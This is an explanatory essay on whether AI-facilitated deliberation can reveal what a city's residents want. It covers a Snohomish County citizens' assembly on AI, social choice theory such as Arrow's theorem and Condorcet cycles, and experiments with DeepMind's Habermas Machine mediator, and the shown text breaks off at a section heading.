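# Can AI-Facilitated Deliberation Tell a City What Its Residents Want?

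## What a city is asking for when it asks what residents want

AI-facilitated deliberation uses artificial intelligence to help large numbers of people discuss a public question and to turn what they say into a result that a government can act on. Most of the software relies on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to read, write and summarise it. Cities have begun to try it for ordinary consultation, such as on planning rules and public services, and some advocates want the results to govern how a city's own AI systems behave. Both uses depend on some notion of a collective will, meaning what a community wants as a body, if there is such a thing. A council never observes that will directly, only the output of a procedure, and another procedure might have produced a different output from the same residents.

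Snohomish County, in Washington State, is a recent case. Journalists had used public records to show that local government workers in the state were using ChatGPT to answer constituents' emails, write speeches and draft policy, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The county council wanted guidance on its own use of AI, and in July 2025 it decided to get it from a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who learn about a question, deliberate and make recommendations. The vote was 3–1, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*. The nonprofit Civic Genius was the convener, the body that runs the process, invites people and decides what they see. Its staff mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and drew a demographically balanced group from the people who replied. The organisers' page, the National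 Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, says the group had 40 members, while KNKX reports 29. Each member received $500 for three weekends, about 40 hours of work according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

On the last day, the members voted anonymously on their phones, and 35 recommendations got the 80% support needed to pass. Members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer an email, humans to make all final decisions, and a new board to oversee the county's systems.

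That is a clear answer, but it comes from 29 people in a county that the consultancy Greene Barrett says has more than 870,000 residents, or roughly one resident in 30,000. In a group that small, one person can easily change a close result. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace whole departments, won 79% and failed. If all 29 members voted, one more vote would have carried it. The convener's choices also mattered. One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres and back to the set topic. She and a few others wrote their own list of environmental proposals, which the facilitators agreed, after some back-and-forth, to print as an appendix.

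### Five ways of asking

A council has cheaper ways to find out what residents think, the most familiar being the public hearing. People must attend at a fixed time, in person or remotely, and speak briefly. At San Diego's council meeting of 16 November 2026, each person who came to the chamber had to fill in a speaker slip and then had one minute per item, up to three minutes in all, according to a transcript in Red Tape Recordings' *City Council Meetings* (2026). A thousand residents speaking for a minute each would take almost 17 hours. Those who come are seldom typical. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish who used to collect feedback for a nearby city, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners are often overrepresented and younger working families absent.

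A hearing also doesn't settle how much weight the speakers should carry. San Diego's council dropped surveillance cameras at that November meeting, which drew memorable commenters (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). A few weeks later, Fresno's council approved automated licence-plate readers despite residents' objections (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). Neither council could learn from the speakers alone what the people who stayed at home thought.

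A poll takes residents only a few minutes and gives them a fixed set of answers. For *Detroiters' Cautious and Conditional Support for Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, Ha, Fan and Ostfeld (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,158 Detroit residents between August and October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the city's population. Support depended heavily on the purpose. Using AI to identify missing children had 57% support, compared with 38% for monitoring the upkeep of neighbourhoods and 30% for managing water systems, while 39% opposed using it to identify crime suspects. A public hearing could not give a council representative figures like these. But respondents could only react to the uses listed in the survey, and they did not hear one another's reasons.

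In opinion mapping, people vote on short statements, many of them written by other participants, and software groups the voters by how they voted. Polis is the best-known open-source platform for this. Opinion mapping takes more effort than a poll but far less than an assembly. Participatory budgeting has a narrower and more practical purpose. Residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund from part of a public budget. The vote can commit real money, which gives people a reason to take it seriously. But a council learns little from it about matters that are not projects, such as whether an algorithm should help decide who gets a benefit.

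### Raw preferences and considered views

Discussions of "what residents want" often blur two distinctions that apply to all five methods. The first is between a raw preference, the answer someone gives on the spot, and a considered view, the answer the same person gives after hearing information and other people's reasons. Facilitated deliberation is discussion under a set procedure meant to move people from a raw preference to a considered view.

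The gap may be wide on AI, because many people have not made up their minds. When Ha and colleagues asked whether the benefits of AI to society outweigh its risks, 22% of Detroiters agreed and more than a third disagreed, but 41% were neutral or did not know. Answers about particular uses clustered around "somewhat", which the researchers read as a sign of tentative views. A council that treated those answers as settled instructions would be reading too much into them. In Snohomish, some members said their views had changed. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI and left seeing its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI daily, came to give more weight to its social effects. A few interviews cannot show how common such changes were, or whether they came from better information or from being in the group.

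The other distinction is between self-selection and random sampling. People who choose to take part may differ from other residents in ways that matter, because they care more, have more free time or belong to a group that told them to come. Random sampling removes that choice in principle, but most processes mix the two. Civic Genius chose its addresses at random, but the people who opened the letter and agreed to give up three weekends selected themselves. Organisers can balance the final group by characteristics they measure, such as age or place of residence, but this does not correct for an interest in politics or a strong dislike of AI unless they measure those too.

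### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers the same questions before and after a structured discussion. He has argued that these difficulties are not just faults of design. Democratic consultation has three goals: political equality, so that everyone's voice counts the same; mass participation; and deliberation. He argues that a process that secures two of them tends to lose the third, which is known as the trilemma.

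*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each pairing. Large-scale voting combines equality with participation, but voters need not think hard about the question. An online forum can offer discussion to anyone who wants it, but organised interests or people with more time then dominate. A deliberative poll or citizens' assembly gives a balanced group time to think but leaves out nearly everybody else. Incentives partly explain why mass participation is hard to combine with careful thought. One vote among hundreds of thousands will almost never change the outcome, so a resident has little to gain from spending evenings on the details of data retention. Conveners who can pay 29 people to do this cannot easily pay a whole county.

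### What AI can do, and why its supporters expect it to help

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries to sort the uses of AI in public participation into nine types. Six jobs matter most here, including informing, translating and moderating. To inform residents, Swindon's council in England built a tool that rewrites technical documents in an easy-to-read format. New York City's participation platform uses AI to translate. AI can also moderate by removing spam and abuse or by sharing out speaking time. An automated facilitator named Alice shared out speaking time in a three-day online deliberation among 514 Chileans.

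The remaining jobs deal more directly with what people say. Opinion-mapping platforms group opinions. An AI summariser turns many written contributions into a short report. Officials in Cambridge, England, who used one on comments about neighbourhood design, estimated that it halved their analysis time. An AI mediator drafts statements that a group might jointly accept, then revises them using the group's comments. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the leading example. Mistakes in these jobs are more serious than a clumsy translation of a web page, because the output may be the only thing the council reads.

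The general argument for using these tools is mainly about cost. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, observe that trained facilitators, venues and payments limit even well-funded deliberation to a few hundred people, while open comment periods attract crowds who never engage with each other. They say that AI can cheaply prompt each additional participant to reflect on their own reasons, cluster and summarise thousands of contributions, and moderate many conversations at once. The added expense is computing time, and its price for work of a given quality has fallen about tenfold a year. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that AI could narrow the gap between lay participants and experts by giving plain-language explanations, and could help auditors trace what became of people's input. Residents' complaints suggest that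 they would welcome this tracing. Overney (2025), in *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication*, notes that people often describe their feedback as going "into a void".

Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose ways to address each goal of the trilemma. For equality, a mediator would choose among its draft statements by an explicit voting rule, which outsiders could inspect and a convener could adjust to protect minorities. For deliberation, AI could supply vetted information and help people who find it hard to put their views into words. For participation, they propose small groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The experiments behind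 the Habermas Machine used groups of up to five, so they did not test this arrangement.

Supporters disagree about how much AI should do. Enríquez and colleagues welcome AI that finds agreement among statements people have written, but they warn that AI that writes the consensus statement itself risks replacing deliberation. An AI mediator writes such statements. Participants can still reject or amend a draft, so the objection is not decisive, though it is stronger when a group is large and few people read the draft closely.

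This eases the trilemma most clearly for the convener. An official who could read 200 comments can now get an account of 20,000. Less has changed for residents. Enríquez and colleagues describe deliberation as inherently slow and say that nobody can compress the work of understanding other views without losing what makes it valuable. Software does not give a shift worker 40 free hours, and people who take part through an open website still select themselves, as they do at an open meeting. Enríquez and colleagues also say the evidence shows that components work in carefully designed settings, not that they work reliably across deployments. The OECD adds that AI cannot repair a weak link between consultation and decisions. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation.

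### Five tests for a result

Whether a result deserves a council's trust depends on several properties, and a process can have some without the others. For example, it may recruit an excellent sample of residents and then misreport what they said.

| Test | What must hold | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Participants' views resemble those of the whole community | Retired homeowners fill a hearing while working parents are absent |
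| Considered | People hear information and opposing reasons before they state a view | A council treats a quick poll answer as a firm instruction, though many respondents had barely thought about the topic |
| Faithful | The report matches what participants said | Of 10,000 comments, 200 raise the effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary files them under "community impact" |
| Robust to manipulation | No organised group, convener or supplier can easily bend the result | An advocacy group enrols supporters from other cities on a platform open to anyone |
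| Checkable | Outsiders can trace the result back to the contributions | A city announces a consensus and withholds the comments |

Weinberg also offers a hypothetical example of a summary that fails on faithfulness. A health consultation is held in three languages, and its summary reduces Spanish speakers' specific worries to a heading about access and affordability. Even the organisers cannot easily tell that anything is missing.

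In July 2025 Washington, D.C., began a pilot of deliberation.io, a platform on which people answer a policy question, read and vote on others' comments, and respond to follow-up questions. The D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer promised a broad range of perspectives and a final report in *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025). According to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, the platform does not verify that participants live in the city. Officials defend this because they want to hear from commuters too, and a researcher on the project says that most users live or work in the city. The choice is reasonable for gathering ideas, but it becomes a weakness on the tests of representativeness and robustness if anyone presents the result as what residents want.

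The city's own account of a listening session that same July raises the other questions. In slides for the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), officials reported that more than 100 residents had given "a unified message" that they wanted a single, trustworthy way into government services. But the slides also show that different groups asked for different things: homeowners wanted a combined record of taxes and permits, while renters wanted a chatbot for rights and benefits. A common theme may connect these requests, but the slides give no count of the people who raised it and report no dissent. An outside check on a summary is most needed when the convener has a budget to defend, and officials here said the feedback validated a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals.

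### What it would mean to align AI with a community

Proposals to "align" a city's AI with its residents use the word in two senses. In the first, public input decides where the city may use AI and on what conditions. The Civic Data Cooperative's evaluation (2025) describes how residents of the Liverpool City Region in England spent four full days and a short online session drawing up a charter of 11 principles for data and AI. Three public bodies agreed to use the charter when they approve and set up large data and AI projects, according to the University of Liverpool's *First-of-its-kind AI Charter to drive responsible data sharing in Liverpool City Region* (2025). The charter guides the officials who approve an AI system and need not change the system itself.

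In the other sense, public input determines how a system behaves, including what a chatbot tells people, when it refuses, and when it hands over to a human. The Snohomish recommendation that residents should always know when they are dealing with an AI communications system is a simple rule of this kind. A city's power to impose such rules varies. Assembly members found Microsoft Copilot and Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras on the county's list of tools. A county can influence the inner workings of these commercial products mainly through its contracts, but it has more control over whether to use them.

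Both kinds of rule must be more specific than a general sentiment. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any system whose audited error rate exceeds 15%. Others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. People who agree that AI should be accurate can disagree about the limit, and the county needs a specific number to decide when to switch a system off.

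## Theory: whether a community has a single will to find

The Snohomish members who disagreed over whether to set the error limit at 5% or 15% could have settled the matter with a vote, but the winning figure may not have been the will of the county. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) draws the classic distinction between the general will, which aims at the common interest, and the "will of all", which is only a sum of private wills. If every household asks for a parking space outside its own door, adding up the requests produces a town with cars along every kerb. The same residents might choose a different plan if each asked what would be good for the town.

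Rousseau thought that a vote could reveal the general will if people answered that second question, and that those who lost should conclude they had been mistaken about it. He also wanted citizens to be well informed but to decide without communicating with one another, because he feared factions. Today's organisers of deliberation also want citizens to be well informed, but they want them to discuss the issue with one another before deciding.

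On this view, there is something for a vote to find. The Marquis de Condorcet later gave the idea some mathematical support with his jury theorem, which the philosopher Christian List reviews in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017). The theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, and that voters judge independently. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 86% of the time in a group of 29, the size of the Snohomish assembly.

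The theorem is suited to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether cameras reduce car theft. Even on those questions, people who have read the same briefing may share its mistakes, so deliberation can make members better informed but less independent. The theorem does not apply to how much privacy a safer street is worth, unless that question also has a correct answer.

### When majorities go round in a circle

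The case for majority rule is strong when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to extra support. Condorcet also discovered that problems start with a third option. Suppose a city can afford one project, and its residents rank three.

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
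|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Library | Bus lane | Park |
| 33% | Bus lane | Park | Library |
| 32% | Park | Library | Bus lane |

The library beats the bus lane by 67% to 33%, and the bus lane beats the park by 68% to 32%. But the park beats the library by 65% to 35%. Whichever one the city builds, there is another option that about two thirds of residents prefer. Each resident ranks the three options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

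A cycle gives great power to whoever sets the agenda, because the project held back until the final vote will beat the winner of the first. If the council compares the library with the bus lane first and then puts the winner against the park, the park wins. If it starts with the bus lane and the park, the library wins.

Other voting rules do produce a winner here. The library wins on first choices and in an instant run-off, where the park drops out and its supporters' votes pass to the library. It also wins under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second. For every 100 voters, the library gets 102 points, the bus lane 101 and the park 97. But if the city's engineers then report that the bus lane is not feasible, the choice flips to the park, which easily beats the library in a straight contest, even though no resident has changed their mind about either.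 A convener who decides which options to show can therefore change the result without altering any votes.

### Arrow's theorem and Riker's conclusion

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to any of these rules. He considered every possible way of turning individual rankings into one collective ranking and set five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
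- Collective rationality: the result is a proper ranking, with no cycles.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose ranking always decides.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Voting on pairs violates the second condition, as in the example above, and the Borda count violates the fourth.

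Giving up independence also encourages strategic voting. If the city counts only first choices, residents who want the bus lane can see that the library, their last choice, is about to win. They can get their second choice, the park, by voting for it instead. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, voters can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely under every rule short of dictatorship.

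The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that if the outcome depends on the voting rule and the agenda as well as on what people prefer, it makes no sense to call it the will of the people. List points out that this argument combines two complaints. One is instability, since in a cycle a majority always wants to replace the current winner. The other is ambiguity, since several defensible rules may give different winners.

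Instability is uncommon in real elections. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head, in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. One theoretical explanation is that cycles need preferences that are almost perfectly balanced against one another, as in the invented city above, and in a large electorate most small departures from that balance make cycles very unlikely. But only about 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had a Condorcet winner. Those polls vary widely in their numbers of options and voters, and a consultation in which anyone can add a proposal may be more like them than like a council election.

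Ambiguity is harder to dismiss, because a voting rule can fail to select the Condorcet winner even when one exists. *BallotRank* discusses two American elections in which this happened under instant run-off voting.

Most theorists now reject Riker's reading, but for different reasons. Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (2006) describes pluralists who think cycles are good for democracy, epistemic democrats who see voting as a way to approximate an independent standard of justice, deliberative democrats who expect discussion to reduce the problem, and others who consider social choice theory irrelevant. Arrow's framework also allows only rankings, so Amartya Sen and others have looked for ways around his impossibility result by adding richer information, such as ratings that show how strongly people feel. List still thinks it is hard to contest that no single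 rule is best everywhere.

Riker's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a city's claim that it has discovered the will of its residents than to its report of how they voted under a rule it published in advance. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question, but someone must first reduce the options to two.

### The discursive dilemma

Residents usually have reasons for their views on policy, and majorities can contradict themselves about those reasons too. Suppose three panellists must decide whether the city should adopt surveillance cameras. They agree that it should do so if and only if cameras cut crime and the loss of privacy is acceptable.

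| | Cameras cut crime | Privacy cost is acceptable | Adopt cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panellist B | Yes | No | No |
| Panellist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panellist's judgments are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This problem, called the discursive dilemma, extends beyond majority voting. List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee a consistent collective view on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of judgments from each member and treats all members alike and all propositions alike.

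The city buys cameras if the panel votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. List notes that the first procedure fits better with deliberative democracy's emphasis on giving reasons, while the second requires only a decision that people may support on different grounds. Neither procedure is neutral, and people can disagree about which propositions are the premises.

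This problem can arise in software that collects votes on separate statements, as opinion-mapping platforms do. A summary could accurately report that most residents think cameras work, that most accept the loss of privacy and that most oppose cameras, even though none of the panellists holds all three views. An AI summariser that removed the contradiction would be making a political choice for the city.

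A high threshold offers some protection against contradictory results. If more than two thirds of a group accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one person must accept all three. If individuals are consistent and everyone votes on everything, the statements therefore cannot contradict each other. Likewise, the 80% rule in Snohomish rules out a contradiction among any four recommendations. But a high threshold also leaves many questions unsettled. For example, the assembly narrowly rejected the proposal on replacing departments, but it would have rejected the opposite proposal too.

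### What deliberation can change

In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) replied to the pessimists that deliberation can help create the conditions under which voting makes sense. In their argument, people do not have to reach agreement, as long as they agree on what they are disagreeing about.

Suppose the residents of the invented city talk and come to see their choice as how much road space to take from cars. The library takes none, the bus lane takes one lane and the park closes the street. People who most want the park now rank the bus lane second, because it is closer to what they want than the library is. Everyone keeps the same first choice, and nobody else changes their ranking. But the bus lane now beats the library by 65% to 35% and still beats the park by 68% to 32%, so there is no longer a cycle.

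Preferences of this kind are single-peaked. The options can be ordered along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles and that the median voter's favourite wins. Preferences in Snohomish's dispute over error limits were probably single-peaked already. A member who wants 5% presumably prefers 10% to 15%, and the median member's figure would beat any other in a majority vote. But even when preferences are single-peaked, other voting rules can pick a different winner. In the invented city, a count of first choices would still pick the library.

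In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on nine of Fishkin's deliberative polls, covering thirteen issues. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings of the options fitted a single line, before and after each weekend of discussion. In the invented city, that share rises from 0.68 to 1.

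Across the thirteen issues, the share of participants whose rankings fit a common scale rose by 0.101 on average. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of the New Haven area discussed whether towns should share property-tax revenue, a subject with an obvious scale from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share rose by 0.147 among people who ended the weekend better informed and by 0.052 among the others, so participants were probably doing more than copying the views of politicians they liked. They did not converge on the same answer. Agreement on a first choice rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average.

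The mean increase was 0.134 on the ten issues that had attracted little or moderate public attention, but −0.006 on the three prominent ones. This is partly because views on the prominent issues were already closer to a single line. Even so, the effect was weakest on disputes that people already cared about, such as the British monarchy, and the same may be true of a city's dispute over surveillance cameras. The evidence is also narrow, since nine of the thirteen issues concerned electricity in Texas and most of the samples had between 130 and 260 people.

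Every issue also had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so there was no cycle for deliberation to remove. But the winning option changed on eight of the thirteen issues. This may matter more to a council than the paradox does, because a majority's preference before the discussion was often a poor guide to its considered one.

Some questions will not fit on a single line, however much people discuss them. Cameras, for example, raise issues of crime, privacy, cost, racial bias and dependence on a supplier. Majority voting can still avoid cycles in such cases, because conditions weaker than single-peakedness also prevent them. One of Sen's requires only that, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, or nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks last. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) traces the appeal of single-peakedness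 to the complaint that full consensus is too demanding and leaves too little room for pluralism. But a shared line can also exclude people. If a convener presents cameras as a trade-off between safety and privacy, a result without cycles becomes more likely, but a resident whose main worry is racial bias has no position on the line that expresses it.

### A set of statements in place of one

Instead of seeking a single answer, a report can contain several statements, chosen so that each sizeable body of opinion is represented in at least one of them. Such a summary resembles a committee elected by proportional representation, and voting theorists have worked out what proportionality requires.

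The basic standard comes from Aziz and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. Suppose n participants each approve some of the available statements, and write Aᵢ for the set that participant i approves. The report has room for a set W of k statements. W provides justified representation if there is no group G of participants for which all three of these hold:

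- |G| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve one of the k places
- ⋂ᵢ∈G Aᵢ ≠ ∅, so its members all approve at least one statement in common
- Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every i in G, so none of them approves anything in the report

Suppose a report on the views of 100 residents has room for four statements, so a group needs at least 25 people to have a claim to one. Sixty residents approve four differently worded statements in favour of cameras. Another 25 approve only a statement that cameras should stay away from clinics and places of worship, and 15 approve only a ban. If the report prints the four most popular statements, all of them favour cameras and the group of 25 is left out, which violates the standard. Replacing one of the four with the statement about clinics fixes the violation. The 15 who want a ban have no claim until the report has room for seven statements, when the threshold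 falls to just over 14. A convener who sets the length of a report therefore also decides how small a minority can be and still be guaranteed a place in it.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) points out that it treats a group as represented as soon as one member is. If one of the 25 people also approves one of the statements in favour of cameras, only 24 are left unrepresented, which is below the threshold, so the original one-sided report passes. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) describe another gap in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. In a report with seven places, two very popular opinions may be enough to meet the standard, which leaves the other five places unconstrained.

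*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter version called balanced justified representation. It assigns each participant to one statement in the report, with the same number of people per statement. The report fails if a group of n/k or more people would all rate some statement outside it at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. The equal numbers stop a report from giving a small camp as much space as a large one. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a report that prints one statement for a view and one against it. Everybody can find their opinion there, but a reader can't tell that one side is far larger. If 80 of 100 residents support a policy and 20 oppose it, a balanced report of five equally long statements gives four to supporters and one to opponents.

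An LLM can produce statements that no participant wrote. Fish and colleagues use it to predict how well a person would say a new statement captures their view, and to write statements that a given number of people would rate highly. Their procedure first looks for the statement that some group of n/k participants would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns that statement to them, sets them aside and repeats the search among everyone left until the report is full. They prove that the result is balanced relative to all possible statements, including ones nobody has thought of.

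The proof assumes that the LLM does both jobs perfectly, so the method has to be tested in practice. In one test, the researchers reduced the written opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy to five statements, then matched 20 people from a new sample of 100 to each statement. Of these 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is encouraging on a subject where a single consensus statement would probably say very little. But participants rated only the statement they were matched to, not whether the five together gave a fair picture of the country.

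A set of statements is better for describing what residents think than for deciding what the city should do. A report can include the cases for and against cameras, but the council must still decide whether to buy them, and Arrow's theorem applies again if the council has three or more options.

A group that needs one statement can still, in theory, protect minorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses a standard called the proportional veto core, under which a subgroup's power to block a statement grows with its size. Roughly, a fifth of participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than four fifths of the alternatives to it. A bare majority therefore cannot impose a statement that a large minority finds close to the worst available.

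### Whether to aim for consensus

Google DeepMind named its AI mediator after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work underlies much of deliberative theory. Several philosophers think the mediator is based on a misreading of him. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, whose moral views it includes and people's autonomy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) presents the argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as a goal towards which discussion should be steered. People who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but they need not reach agreement.

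Palomo Hernández (2025) notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation* that Habermas himself has called consensus "unattainable". The Habermas Machine always ends by selecting a statement, so it has no way to show that the parties cannot be reconciled. Its output may then look like the final result of collective reasoning when it ought to stay open to challenge. Palomo Hernández also objects that the system tries to satisfy people's preferences, whereas deliberation should let them ask what their preferences ought to be.

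A convener who requires everyone to agree may also get less truthful information from participants. In jury models that List reviews, members who disagree about how much evidence a conviction requires may gain by misreporting what they know, and a unanimity rule encourages this more than majority rule does.

Some of these objections have good answers. A council must act by a certain date, and doing nothing is also a decision, so it is useful to know which proposal most people could accept. Residents can support the same rule on cameras for different reasons without pretending to share a philosophy. The mediator always produces a statement, but this does less harm if the convener publishes how many people endorsed it and what the others objected to. Zaghouani would require every draft to include a line naming the unresolved value conflicts. Software can also serve goals other than consensus.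 Enríquez and colleagues describe good deliberation as transforming disagreement, so that people become better informed and more willing to accept results they did not at first want.

The objection about how people take part is harder to answer. In the procedure that Palomo Hernández describes, participants write an opinion, rank some drafts, comment on the winner and rank again, all in private. They may well reflect, but they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. A better rule for choosing statements would not change that. The convener would also have to let participants argue with each other, as they did in Snohomish, which would bring back much of the cost that makes AI an attractive alternative.

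## Experiments on AI mediators and on people's reactions to them

The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart by design. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modelled it on a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. This avoids some common problems of meetings, such as confident speakers dominating or people hiding unpopular views. The researchers collected their data in 2023 from 5,734 people in the UK, using a model called Chinchilla. That model is now several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the procedure than about how well a current model would write.

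### From five opinions to one statement

A typical group had five members, who spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through these steps:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, with reasons.
2. An LLM drafts 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A smaller model reads one participant's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
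4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule selects one.
6. Each participant writes a critique of it. The system drafts new candidates that take account of the critiques, and the group ranks again.
7. Participants say whether they prefer the original statement or the revised one.

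The predicting model learned from rankings that earlier participants had given. For each person, it gives every candidate a score, r. Its training assumes that the probability of someone preferring statement s to statement t depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(s preferred to t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_s − r_t))

If two statements have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being ranked above the other, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's real rankings as closely as possible. In their 2026 reassessment, Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election, which chooses among the drafts, did more than any other part of the system, including the drafting, to produce statements that groups endorsed.

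The voting rule is the Schulze method. Suppose five people rank three candidate statements like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Only one of the five people ranks B first, but three prefer B to A and three prefer B to C. The Schulze method therefore selects B, because it always selects an option that beats every other option head-to-head. An instant run-off would eliminate B, transfer its one vote to A and elect A by three votes to two. If A and C are the statements of two opposing camps, B is a sensible choice for a mediator looking for common ground, because nobody ranks it last.

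When the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its smallest majority. In the invented city's choice of project, the library beats the bus lane with 67% and the bus lane beats the park with 68%, so the chain from the library to the park is rated 67%. The park beats the library directly, but with only 65%, so the library wins. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote under this method, which is useful when an LLM may phrase the same idea in ten ways.

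The outcome still depends on the candidate statements, as it does under any voting rule, and here an LLM writes them. A statement that would have beaten all the others cannot win if the LLM never writes it. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact duplicates but used no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse.

### Comparisons with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

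The machine's lead over the human mediators was modest, and those mediators were amateurs. They also had no critique round, so the experiment compared first drafts rather than whole mediations. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. After adjusting for length, Tessler and colleagues still found that people agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. A separate panel of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's position. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

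Cost may matter more to a city than the 12-point gap. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Even if the two had tied, the machine would be attractive to a city with hundreds of small groups and no budget for facilitators.

The critiques improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. People may like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everybody wrote critiques and then ranked statements, some of which came from a version of the system that had not received the critiques. Participants gave higher ranks to the statements that used the critiques. This is good evidence that the system responds to what people write and does not just produce agreeable prose.

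Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. For groups of five with nobody neutral, that is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

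Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The likely cause is working towards a joint statement, whoever drafts it. A council that can afford human mediators may therefore get the same benefit from them.

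It is harder to tell whether people converged because they had heard good reasons. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This difference could reflect persuasion or a wish to fit in. Participants who saw more statements leaning towards the majority were not significantly more likely to move that way, which is evidence against simple exposure as the cause but does not rule out conformity.

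### The weight of minority opinions

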